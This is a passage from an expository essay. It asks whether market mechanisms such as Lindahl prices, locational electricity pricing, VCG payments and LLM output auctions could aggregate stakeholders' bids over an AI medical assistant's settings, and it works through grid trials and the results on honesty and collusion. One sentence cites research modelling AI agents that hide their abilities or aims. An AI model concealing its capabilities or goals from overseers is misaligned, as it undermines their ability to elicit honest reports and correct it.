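| Clinicians | 50 − 3*q* | $35 |
| Insurer | 20 − *q* | $15 |
| Total | 150 − 10*q* | $100 |

The total equals $100 at five hours, so five hours is the best amount. No single price would lead every group to choose it. If each group had to pay the full $100 an hour, none of them would buy any review, although together they value the first hour at nearly $150. If they split the cost equally at $33.33 each, patients would want about 7.8 hours, clinicians about 5.6 and the insurer none.

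Setting a different price for each participant can lead them all to want the same number of hours. Patients want exactly five hours at $50 an hour, as do clinicians at $35 and the insurer at $15. These are called Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, who proposed the idea in 1919. Whereas everyone at a node in a grid market can look up the same price, the operator here needs a separate price for each participant and can work it out only from what that participant reports.

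This gives people a reason to understate. Suppose the patients' representative reports a value $20 lower for every hour. The total then reaches $100 at three hours, and the patients' price falls to $42. They lose two hours of review but pay $126 a day instead of $250, which leaves them $12 better off. The clinicians and the insurer are $32 worse off between them. Economists call this free riding, and it tends to get worse as the group grows, because each person's report has less effect on the quantity and more of the saving goes to the person who understates. A grid buyer that bids too low may go without power, since it cannot use its neighbour's.

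Grids also have public goods, such as the reserve capacity that protects every customer. But administrators set the amount of reserve, and bids only help find the cheapest way to provide it. Grids are therefore a rather poor precedent for deciding how much of a public good to provide by adding up its beneficiaries' bids.

### Three stakeholders and one setting

We can test the other premises with a simpler case, in which the hospital network must choose between two settings, X and Y. Under X, the assistant tells patients about every reasonable treatment, including those the insurer does not normally cover. Under Y, it starts with covered treatments and mentions others only if the patient asks. Each group has one representative, who bids on its behalf in any common unit of money.

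| Stakeholder | Value of X over Y |
|---|---|
| Patients | +6 |
| Clinicians | +3 |
| Insurer | −8 |
| Total | +1 |

Maximising total benefit selects X by a margin of 1. A majority vote would also select X, but would do so even if the insurer stood to lose 80.

The Lindahl prices here include a payment to the loser. Patients could pay 5.5 and clinicians 2.5, giving the insurer the 8 it needs to be no worse off. A uniform price fails because it would have to be a payment of 8 to win over the insurer, and paying everybody 8 would cost 24 for a gain of 1.

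The narrow margin also tempts participants to misreport their values. If nobody has to pay, the insurer can claim a loss of 10 and get Y. If the supporters of X pay what they bid, patients may offer 5.2 and clinicians 2.2, each hoping the other will make up the difference. The total of 7.4 is less than 8, so Y wins even though X is worth more. Pivot payments, which charge a participant for changing the outcome, are one attempt to prevent such misreporting.

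### Household devices that bid

Transactive energy, which Kiesling recommends as a lesson for AI governance, extends market clearing to ordinary appliances. In the essay on Knowledge Problem, Kiesling distinguishes systems that send devices a price set in advance from systems that derive the price from the devices' bids. Kiesling argues that only a system that uses bids corrects itself, because each new price brings demand back towards what the line can carry. Training on a reward has no such target, so it keeps pushing the score up even after the score has stopped tracking what people want.

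Kiesling was responding to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, in which the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris model AI agents that may hide their abilities or aims, and study how to get honest reports from them. A grid-style mechanism for setting objectives instead needs honest reports from people.

Kiesling's evidence is the trial on the Olympic Peninsula. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects*, describe how it worked. Residents did not type in bids. Each chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, with names such as "maximum comfort" or "balanced economy", and software turned these into a bid every five minutes. For a home that needed cooling, the formula was

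$$P_{bid} = P_{avg} + (T - T_{set}) \times \frac{k\,\sigma}{T_{max} - T_{set}}$$

*T* is the current temperature, *T_set* is the resident's preferred temperature, and *T_max* is the highest the resident will accept. *P_avg* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the price over the past 24 hours. The comfort setting determines *k* and *T_max*.

Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour, σ is $25 and *k* is 1. A home at 74°F, with a preferred temperature of 72°F and a limit of 76°F, bids $87.50. If the market clears at $100, the air conditioner stays off. The home may be warmer by the next round, which would raise its bid.

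The formula shares out scarce power sensibly, because the least comfortable homes tend to bid the most. But if the average price and σ both doubled, the same home at the same temperature would bid $175, although nobody in it would value cool air any more. The trial therefore offers little support for premise 2, because the bids show who wants power most at a given moment but not what it is worth to them.

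### What the Olympic Peninsula trial found

The results are also more modest than Kiesling's summary suggests. The trial had 112 homes, in four groups of roughly equal size. Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, put 30 of the households that originally enrolled on the real-time contract, the only one under which homes bid. Other homes paid a fixed price or a time-of-use price, which followed a timetable of cheap and expensive hours. A control group had the equipment but no contract. Hammerstrom and colleagues report these figures:

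| Group | Average saving against the control group | Average daily use, April to December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | none | 47 kWh |
| Fixed price | 2% | 49 kWh |
| Time-of-use | 30% | 39 kWh |
| Real-time | 27% | 47 kWh |

So households on a simple timetable saved slightly more than those in the auction, and used less electricity. Everyone kept paying their utility as usual, so these savings didn't reduce real bills. The project gave each household on a contract a cash account, deducted the cost of its electricity at the experimental prices and let it keep the rest. Staff then adjusted the accounts to stay within budget and keep their promise of about $150 per home. Real-time households received $150.54 on average, while the control group, which had no prices to respond to, received $150.

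The local line was virtual, although Kiesling calls its limit real and binding. The homes were in several places, including a few in Oregon, and the project's software added up their demand as though one line served them all. Some of the generators were also simulated. Project staff set the limit at 1,500 kilowatts until late September, during which time demand never exceeded 649 kilowatts. They then set it at 500 until early December and at 750 until the end of March.

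The market kept imports within those limits in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute rounds. But the homes that responded to prices contributed only about 75 kilowatts of adjustable demand, while generators contributed up to about 350 kilowatts under the 750-kilowatt limit. Chassin and Kiesling calculated the 15 to 17% cut in peak demand by comparing the real-time group's use with an estimate of what it would have used otherwise. Hammerstrom and colleagues found that time-of-use prices did most to reduce households' usual peaks. In their view, real-time prices had the advantage of working when the line was actually full.

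The trial also provides limited evidence about what the residents wanted. About two thirds of the recorded thermostat choices were the balanced setting, the default for every real-time household, and 55% of those who answered the final survey could not remember which contract they had. This was good for automation, since people could set their preferences once and forget them. But it is hard to know whether someone who never changes a default has endorsed it, and the same doubt would apply to software that bid on users' behalf over how an AI system behaves.

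A later trial in Ohio used a real tariff approved by the state regulator. Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues (2014), in *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*, studied about 200 homes on four local lines during the summer of 2013. Bills for the bidding homes were about 5% lower than those calculated for a control group, partly because the company paid customers for flexibility. The operators staged shortages by setting limits on the lines below the current load. They did this so often that the resulting price spikes raised the σ in the bidding formula, which made the thermostats respond less to ordinary price changes.

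Both trials support bidding for a scarce resource that people use separately, so their lessons apply most naturally to computing time. They offer little guidance on single answers, and almost none on shared settings. The trials did contain shared settings, but people chose them without bidding. Family members share one living-room temperature, and they had to agree on it before the thermostat could bid. On the Olympic Peninsula, the staff who ran two municipal pumping stations worried that the market would let their reservoirs run low. After a series of telephone meetings, the project agreed to what was effectively a safety rule, that it would stop curtailing the pumps whenever the water was more than three feet below full.

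Much of this leaves Kiesling's case for continual correction intact. Developers could measure how a deployed system behaves and adjust it regularly, with or without bids. But a power line has a known limit and a meter, while no one could measure an AI system's departures from a target until stakeholders agreed on it, and stakeholders who value X at +6 and −8 do not agree. Kiesling recognizes that a market needs an institution with the authority to change its rules. For shared settings, that institution would have to settle much of what prices settle on a grid.

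### Competition among AI providers

One could also leave the matter to ordinary competition, with many companies offering models and people choosing among them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, analyse how well this could work for a single user. Their main condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own:

$$u(a, y) \approx \sum_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c$$

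Here *u* is the user's benefit from taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, each *U* is one provider's benefit, the weights *w* are not negative, and *c* is a constant.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model favours good treatment but is also biased towards its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has a model, the biases cancel out and the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's goal. If one company has no model, the average is biased against its drugs.

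Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. The result needs the fewest further assumptions when the user tests all the models and commits to the best one. To check whether the condition is realistic, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, then again under up to 100 rewordings of it. The best mixture of the reworded versions came substantially closer to the original judgements than any single version did.

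This is a serious alternative when the person choosing the model is the only one whose interests are at stake. But it does not aggregate valuations. Each provider keeps its own goals, and competition pushes it to serve whoever makes the choice. In the hospital example, the network selects one assistant for all its patients. Even if each patient could choose, they would presumably pick assistants that follow X, and their decisions would not account for the insurer's loss of 8.

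## Whether bidders would tell the truth

The result of a clearing calculation depends on the bids, and Premise 2 requires them to be honest. But the patients' representative gained by understating the value of the nurse's review, and the insurer could get setting Y by exaggerating its loss. Whether bidders do best by bidding honestly depends largely on the payment rules.

Economists say that a mechanism has *incentive compatibility* if no participant gains by misreporting what it values. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if this holds whatever the other participants report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the standard condition, which in simpler notation is:

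$$u_i(t_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

Here *t* is an honest report by participant *i*, *r*ᵢ is any other report it could make, and *r*₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports. *u* is the participant's true benefit from the resulting outcome, after any payment. The inequality must hold for every participant and every possible set of reports. Weaker versions require only that honesty is best on average, given what participants believe about one another.

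*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) explains that designers value the strict version because participants need not study their rivals, and those who lack the skill to play strategically are at no disadvantage. This matters for the medical assistant because an insurer can hire analysts to work out its bids and a patients' group probably cannot.

### How a seller gains by overstating its cost

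Grid markets that use LMPs are not strategyproof. In the two-node example, suppose that one company owns all the generators at B, which cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run. If it offers at $50, it sells 100 MWh at cost and makes no profit. Now add a rival at B that offers power at $60. The company can raise its own offer to $59.99 and still be the cheaper of the two. It sells the same 100 MWh, the price at B rises to $59.99, and the company makes $999 an hour. Customers at B pay $1,998 more, because the higher price also applies to the 100 MWh that arrive over the line. (With no rival at all, the company would be a pivotal seller and could name almost any price.)

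The right plant still runs, so the false offer only transfers money. But the company has to guess what its rival will offer. If it expects $60 and the rival offers its true cost of $55, the operator will choose the rival, and the power will cost $500 more to produce than it should.

Jain (2013) showed that on larger networks, sellers facing LMPs may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever the offers, at least one seller wants to change its own. Where an equilibrium exists, its schedule can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor. Jain also showed that an equilibrium with the least-cost schedule is guaranteed if no line is full or if every node has at least two generators. With the rival present, node B has two competing sellers and the right plant runs in equilibrium, but customers still pay almost $60 for power that costs $50 to produce.

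Some engineers nevertheless describe LMPs as incentive compatible. *On the Stability, Economic Efficiency and Incentive Compatibility of Electricity Market Dynamics*, by You, Jiang and colleagues, does so because each generator's price matches the cost of its last unit. A generator that treats the price as fixed then wants to produce exactly what the operator has scheduled. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) accepts that LMPs encourage honest offers when generators treat the price as fixed, but notes that this assumption often fails in practice. It fails for the company at B, whose own offer sets the price.

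### Why the gain shrinks in a large market

The assumption becomes more accurate as the number of competitors grows. In *On the Relationship between the VCG Mechanism and Market Clearing*, Tanaka, Li and Uchida analyze a market with *N* identical generators, where producing *x* units costs *x*² and total demand is *N* units. If every generator is honest, each produces one unit, receives a price of 2 and makes a profit of 1. If only one misstates its cost, it does best by multiplying the true cost by 1 + 1/(*N* − 1), which raises its profit by 1/(*N*² − 1).

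| Generators | Best overstatement of cost | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

Azevedo and Budish turn this pattern into a general test. They call a mechanism *strategyproof in the large* if truthful reporting becomes a participant's best strategy as the number of participants grows, for any likely mix of reports from the others. Auctions that charge every winner the same market-clearing price pass the test, but auctions that charge winners their own bids fail it, because a bidder saves money by bidding less no matter how many rivals it has.

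Evidence from government debt auctions supports the distinction. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found bidders understated their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions, but only negligibly in uniform-price auctions with as few as 13 bidders. This is fairly encouraging for grid markets, although a generator is restrained only by competitors who can deliver power to the same node. While the line to B is full, even a thousand generators at A would not restrain the company at B.

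A guarantee of near-honesty is also weaker than a guarantee of honesty. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that the weaker guarantee assumes each participant will settle for an approximately optimal strategy. A generating company may well keep looking for a better one, since 1% of its profit could pay for a team of analysts.

### Why large numbers do not help with a shared setting

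Suppose 1,000 patients each value setting X at $10 more than Y, and the insurer needs $5,000 to be no worse off under X. If patients pay what they bid, a patient who expects the other 999 to be honest can bid nothing and save $10, because the others' $9,990 is enough to secure X. The saving would still be $10 with a million patients. If every patient does this, Y wins, although X would have produced a net gain of $5,000.

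Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism is strategyproof in the large if no participant would prefer another's outcome, including what that participant pays. Buyers at a grid node have little reason to envy each other, because they all face one price and each takes the quantity it wants. A shared setting does not meet this condition, because a patient who bid $10 would prefer the outcome of one who bid nothing and got the same assistant, however large the group is.

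Dropping the payments does not solve the problem, because people could then exaggerate for free. One patient who claimed X was worth a million dollars would decide the matter for everybody. The operator could cap the claims, but then everyone who cares about the outcome would do best to claim the maximum, which is much the same as holding a vote.

### Charging people for the loss they cause

The best-known way to make honesty pay is the VCG mechanism, or pivot mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports a valuation of each outcome, and the operator picks the outcome *x*\* with the highest reported total. Each participant then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

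$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

The hats mark reported valuations. The first term is the most value the others could have had if participant *i* had not taken part, and the second is the value they get when *i* does.

The proof that this is strategyproof takes only a few lines. Subtract the payment from the participant's true benefit:

$$v_i(x^*) - p_i = \left[v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*)\right] - \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x)$$

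Participant *i* cannot affect the last term, which depends only on other participants' reports, and can affect the bracket only by changing which outcome the operator picks. If *i* reports honestly, the operator picks the outcome that maximizes the bracket, so no false report can do better, whatever the others report.

With honest reports, the hospital network's three stakeholders would pay as follows:

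| Stakeholder | Value of X over Y | Others' total for X over Y | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | +6 | −5 | 5 | +1 |
| Clinicians | +3 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| Insurer | −8 | +9 | 0 | −8 |

X wins by 1. Without the patients, Y would have won, and the clinicians and the insurer together would have been 5 better off, so the patients pay 5. By the same calculation, the clinicians pay 2. The insurer pays nothing because X would have won without it.

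The tricks that worked earlier now fail. If the insurer claims a loss of 10, Y wins, but the insurer pays 9 to avoid a loss of 8. If the patients report 5.2 instead of 6, X still wins and they still pay 5. If they report 4, Y wins and they lose their net gain of 1.

### The money left over

The payments total 7, but the decision creates a benefit of only 1. If the money left the group, the three stakeholders would together be 6 worse off than if the network had chosen Y without payments. They would want the money back, but refunding it can undo the incentive to bid honestly.

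Suppose the network returns the 7 in equal shares of about 2.33. The insurer can then exaggerate its loss to 8.9. X still wins, by 0.1, but the patients now owe 5.9 and the clinicians 2.9. Their payments total 8.8, so the insurer's share rises to about 2.93, and it gains 0.6 by lying.

The safe course is to give the money to someone who has no influence on the bids and no stake in the outcome. Such a recipient may be hard to find for an AI system that affects most of society. The developer would be a poor choice because it would earn the most when stakeholders were strongly and evenly divided, which would give it a reason to offer them divisive choices.

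The surplus tends to disappear when thousands of people bid for themselves, since hardly anyone is then pivotal. But people who almost never affect the result have little reason to bid carefully. A few well-staffed representatives would take more care, but they would also generate the large payments.

### Collusion and false names

VCG protects against one participant lying alone, but not against collusion. Suppose the patients and clinicians agree to report 20 each. X wins by 32. If either group were absent, X would still win by 12, so neither group is pivotal or pays anything. They keep their full benefits of 6 and 3, whereas truthful reports would leave them with 1 each after payments.

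The patients and clinicians could get X this way even if it did more harm than good. If the insurer's true loss were 15, X would destroy 6 more in value than it created, and the same two reports would still secure it for free. The agreement is also more stable than an ordinary cartel, whose members can usually profit by cheating on one another. If the patients went back to honestly reporting 6 while the clinicians kept reporting 20, the patients would still get X without paying, so they have no reason to break the deal.

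One participant can do the same by bidding under two names. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an operator needs 800 MW and has an offer of $600 for the whole amount. A seller whose true cost is, say, $1,000 should lose. But it can enter as two companies, each offering 400 MW for nothing. The operator pays each company $600, because if either were absent it would have had to accept the $600 offer. The seller collects $1,200 and makes a $200 profit. In the hospital's auction, a patients' group that registered twice could win X for free without the clinicians' help.

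### Why grid operators do not use VCG

Power engineers have tested VCG as a replacement for LMPs. Xu and Low (2015), in *An Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Wholesale Electricity Markets*, proved that for the same offers it always leads to higher prices per unit. The difference was about 4% on two standard test grids. Karaca and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with honest offers throughout:

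| Test grid | Cost of generation | Paid under LMPs | Paid under VCG | Extra under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | $7,643 | $10,105 | $10,513 | 4.0% |
| 30 nodes | $565 | $717 | $746 | 4.1% |
| 118 nodes | $125,948 | $167,056 | $169,300 | 1.3% |
| 14 nodes, tight line limits | $9,715 | $10,361 | $11,432 | 10.3% |

These figures probably overstate the cost of switching, because only VCG gives sellers a reason to make honest offers. At node B, VCG would pay the company $6,000 for its 100 MWh, since without the company the operator would have to buy from the rival at $60. Under LMPs the company could get $5,999 by offering $59.99. VCG therefore gives the company about the same profit as it could have made by raising its offer above its cost. But under VCG the company doesn't have to guess the rival's offer, which removes the risk that a wrong guess causes the more expensive plant to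 run.

Someone would still have to provide the extra money, and Tanaka and colleagues name the lack of a balanced budget as a prominent reason why VCG is rare in practice. The payments are also harder to explain, because two generators at the same node can receive different amounts per megawatt-hour. A seller could no longer check its payment against one published price.

Collusion is probably the more serious obstacle. In a four-node example from Karaca and colleagues, one plant can supply everything at a true cost of $140. Two more expensive plants agree to offer their power for nothing and displace it. Each makes a profit of $10, the operator's bill rises from $260 to $280, and the true cost of generation rises from $140 to $260. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) explains that VCG is certain to resist such schemes only when the market's constraints have a special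 structure, which power networks generally lack. The same companies also meet in these markets day after day, so they have many chances to coordinate. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the multi-item Vickrey auction as popular among academics but little used in practice.

LMPs are not strategyproof, but they do resist some kinds of manipulation. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* proves that when costs and constraints are well behaved (with no start-up costs, for example), LMPs belong to a class of *core-selecting* payment rules. Under these rules, no group of sellers could offer the operator a better deal by leaving the others out, and losing bidders cannot profit by colluding or using false names. The tradeoff is that a single winner can gain by inflating its offer. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for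 Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) also observes that no mechanism can stop all the bidders from inflating their offers at once.

### What no mechanism can do

A cleverer design might seem able to keep VCG's honesty without its costs. Several theorems set limits on this.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one outcome from people's rankings without using payments or chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may hold any ranking, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. A developer who lets all stakeholders influence the choice among three or more settings, without payments or chance, therefore cannot be sure that honesty is always their best policy.

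The theorem does not apply in two cases. If there are only two settings, a majority vote is strategyproof. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, picking the median favourite is also strategyproof. The hours of nurse review fit the second case. With the cost split equally, the median group wanted about 5.6 hours, not far from the best amount of five. The two are close only by luck, because the median would still be 5.6 if the patients valued the review ten times as much.

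Green and Laffont's results cover rules with payments. If people's valuations can take any value, no mechanism can be strategyproof, always choose the outcome with the highest total, and always have payments that sum to zero. Two people are enough to show why. Let *a* and *b* be their values for X over Y. The only payments that make an efficient choice strategyproof are those of the VCG type, in which each person receives the other's reported benefit and pays a charge *h* that depends only on the other's report. For the budget to balance, the charges must satisfy

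$$h_1(b) + h_2(a) = \max(a + b,\, 0)$$

for every *a* and *b*. Let each value be either 1 or −1. Adding the equations for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives 2 on the right, while adding those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives 0. The left sides of the two sums are identical, so no such charges exist. The hospital network can't escape the leftover 7 by finding a better refund formula, unless it gives up either honesty or the best choice in some cases.

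Designers can balance the budget if they accept a narrower or weaker guarantee. *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) balances it for a special class of systems by multiplying one term of the VCG payments by a constant. Rayati and Teneketzis (2022), in *Electricity Market Design and Implementation*, treat power flow as a public-goods problem and obtain both a balanced budget and the best schedule. Their guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which participants reach through repeated rounds of messages, so participants can no longer count on honesty being best regardless of what the others do. Stakeholders in an AI system would also have to reach that equilibrium, which may be much harder for patients' groups than reporting a value.

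Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem concerns voluntary trade between one buyer and one seller. Each knows only its own value for the item, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. No mechanism can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or brings in outside money. This holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best strategy on average. If the insurer had a right to setting Y, the patients would have to buy X from it. The insurer would overstate its loss, the patients would understate their gain, and some worthwhile deals would fail.

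In markets for private goods such as electricity, this problem shrinks as the number of traders grows, but for shared settings it gets worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They proved under mild conditions that as the group grows, the chance of reaching a "yes" when it would be efficient falls to zero. The hospital network could avoid both results by making participation compulsory, as the pivot mechanism in effect does, but then the insurer loses 8 and receives nothing.

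None of these theorems accounts for collusion. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) does, and its result is the most damaging to the idea of bidding over shared settings. The paper requires that no individual or group can gain by misreporting, whatever participants believe about one another, and that the mechanism treats everyone alike. Only voting mechanisms meet these requirements, so the outcome can depend on how many people favour each option but not on how much they care.

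Groups can exploit a mechanism that measures how much people care. In one example, ten people consider a public good that costs 4 per head. Seven of them value it at 3 each and three value it at 10 each, so its total value is 51 and its cost is 40. Under VCG with equal cost shares, no single person's report changes the outcome, so everyone pays 4 and the seven lose 1 each. If all seven claim to value the good at zero, the reported total falls to 30 and the project fails. Each of the seven is then 1 better off, while the other three together lose the 18 they would have gained.

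A designer who wants bids to measure how much people care therefore has to accept some risk of collusion and try to police it. Grid sellers who coordinate their offers risk breaking the law, but patients and clinicians who agree to back the same setting are doing what interest groups ordinarily do, so a rule against it would be hard to justify or enforce.

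## Auctions that already let bids shape a language model

Since 2023, researchers have designed several mechanisms in which bids or reports change what a language model writes. In the earliest ones, advertisers bid to be mentioned in a single answer. Later work applies similar ideas to training, where the outcome is a setting that all participants share.

### The token auction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) turned this step into an auction in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. They envisioned web page advertisements that, for example, an airline and a Hawaiian resort could share.

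Each advertiser *i* supplies its own language model, which gives a probability *p* for each next token *t*, and a single number, the bid *b*. The platform mixes the probabilities in proportion to the bids:

$$q(t) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Suppose the next word must be "flight" or "resort". The airline's model gives "flight" a 90% chance and the resort's model gives it 10%. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, "flight" has a 70% chance.

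Payments follow the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "flight" if the number is below that word's probability. If the number is 0.05, the airline pays nothing, because "flight" would have appeared even if the airline had bid zero. If the number is 0.5, the airline pays 1, because 1 is the lowest bid that would have raised the probability of "flight" to 0.5. If the number is 0.8, the platform writes "resort" and the airline pays nothing.

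Dütting and colleagues assume very little about what advertisers want. An advertiser prefers one mixture to another only if every token's probability is at least as close to the advertiser's target for that token, and on the same side of it. Under that assumption, a higher bid never makes the mixture worse for the bidder. Another natural rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, does not guarantee this. If two equal bidders both want a token to have a 50% chance but disagree about the other tokens, that rule can give it 56%.

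The auction's weak point is that an advertiser might gain by misreporting its language model. In the two-word example, the airline can do this easily. If it reports a model that picks "flight" 100% of the time, the chance of "flight" rises to 77.5%, closer to the 90% the airline really wants, and the price when the random number is 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.8. Dütting and colleagues assume that the platform knows each advertiser's model, and they consider it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misreport it, because language models are so opaque.

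"Mechanism Design for Large Language Models" demonstrates its auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, instructed to advertise the fictional Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When the airline's share of the total bid was between 40% and 75%, the text advertised both companies. At 25%, it advertised only the resort. A second test used two direct competitors, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel. When their bids were nearly equal, the model advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder.

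Dütting and colleagues expect further training to prevent such errors. But mixing opposed positions word by word could cause more serious problems in a medical answer, where a blend of "start treatment" and "wait" might be advice that neither the parents nor the insurer would accept.

### MOSAIC, an auction over whole answers

An advertiser in a token auction can also pay for words that become less useful to it because of the words that follow. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, give the example of an airline that pays for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then loses the auction for the token where its name should go. They also point out that advertisers can easily manipulate the token auction by misreporting their models. The paper's mechanism, MOSAIC, takes bids on complete answers.

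Each advertiser reports a reward *r* for each candidate answer *y*. The user does not bid. A reference model, which writes useful answers without trying to advertise, represents the user's interests. The platform looks for the distribution of answers π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i r_i(y)\Big] - \tau\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

*D* measures how far the answers depart from the reference model's, and τ is the weight on that departure. Developers use the same formula in training, with a reward model's score in place of the advertisers' total.

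The formula resembles the grid operator's calculation, which also adds up stated benefits and subtracts a cost. But generators state their own costs, while the platform chooses τ and so decides how much the user's interests count.

The best distribution is known to be

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

The platform cannot draw answers from it directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. Training a new model for each question would take far too much computation.

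Plain VCG does not work here because its guarantee of honesty depends on the operator always finding the outcome with the highest reported total. Suppose the platform's search stops at an answer worth 8 in total when another is worth 10. VCG ties an advertiser's net benefit to the total, so an advertiser who could steer the search to the better answer with a false report would gain 2 by lying.

MOSAIC avoids the search by choosing from a fixed number of candidate answers written by a model. The advertisers' models and the reference model score each candidate. The platform then picks one at random, with probabilities given by the formula above, corrected for how likely the generating model was to write each candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the best one.

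The payments make honesty the best strategy even with only a few candidates. A higher reported reward for a candidate always makes that candidate more likely, and the selection rule as a whole satisfies a stronger version of this condition, called cyclic monotonicity. A theorem by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet then supplies payments that reward honesty on average over the random draw. An honest advertiser's expected net benefit is

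$$U_i = \tau \log \sum_j \pi_{-i}(y_j)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_i(y_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

where π₋ᵢ gives the probabilities that the candidates would have had without advertiser *i*.

The hospital network's stakeholders could use the same rule. Suppose there are two candidate answers, one written under setting X and one under setting Y. The reference model gives them equal probability, and τ is 1. If the stakeholders' total is 1 higher for X than for Y, the answer under X has a 73% chance of being chosen.

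| Stakeholder | Value of X over Y | Expected value | Payment | Net result | Net result under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | +6 | +4.39 | 3.08 | +1.31 | +1 |
| Clinicians | +3 | +2.19 | 1.01 | +1.19 | +1 |
| Insurer | −8 | −5.85 | 1.84 | −7.69 | −8 |

Everyone does slightly better than under VCG, but the payments still total 5.93 and must go to someone outside the group. The insurer pays 1.84 to raise the chance of Y from almost nothing to 27%, and still loses heavily. Soumalias and colleagues show that such losses are unavoidable for a truthful mechanism that approximates the best distribution, because participants can dislike every likely answer. They guarantee only that an advertiser with no negative rewards will not lose on average. Unlike the outcome of an ordinary auction, an AI system's answer can harm people who did not bid.

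Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC in 1,250 runs, using 50 questions with 25 random seeds each. Each question had two fictional advertisers, and the reference model was Llama 2, a now very old open model. When the reference model wrote the candidates, it rarely mentioned the advertisers, so bidding had little effect. When it was instructed to try to mention them, four candidates came closer to the best distribution than 20 had without that instruction. Twenty candidates nearly reached it, using about as much computation as five ordinary answers.

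Bids can only select among the candidate answers, much as they could only select among the settings on a menu, so the instructions for writing the candidates mattered a great deal. Advertisers supply the short descriptions of themselves that go into those instructions. The guarantee of honesty applies to a given set of candidates and doesn't cover the descriptions, so somebody has to check them separately.

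### Advertisements retrieved into answers

Many chatbots look up relevant documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) replace the documents with advertisements. They divide an answer into segments, such as sentences, and auction an ad slot in each.

An advertiser bids what a click is worth to it. For each advertisement, the platform multiplies the bid by a score for relevance to the user's question and then by a random factor, and the highest result wins. The winner pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors. The chance that advertisement *i* wins is

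$$\frac{b_i q_i}{\sum_j b_j q_j}$$

where *q* is the relevance score.

Once the platform has drawn the random factors, this is an ordinary second-price auction, so advertisers do best by bidding honestly. The proof assumes that relevance scores are proportional to the real chance of a click, and that an advertiser's total benefit is the sum of its benefits from each segment.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues ran several scenarios 500 times each, always with a user asking for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In the main scenario, a fictional bookshop and another company both bid 3. The operator's estimate of relevance, which counted as much as the bid, was 0.87 for the bookshop and 0.36 for the other company. The bookshop won 54% of the time and the other company won 22%.

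Hajiaghayi and colleagues also compared two ways of placing advertisements in three sentences. Auctioning each sentence separately, with repeats allowed, earned revenue of 0.371 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Choosing three advertisements at once and letting the model place them earned 0.238, but the text was closer to what the model would have written without advertisements, with a similarity of 0.715 against 0.700. They conclude that operators face a trade-off between revenue and quality. The difference in quality is small, though, and this similarity is only a rough measure of what the user wants.

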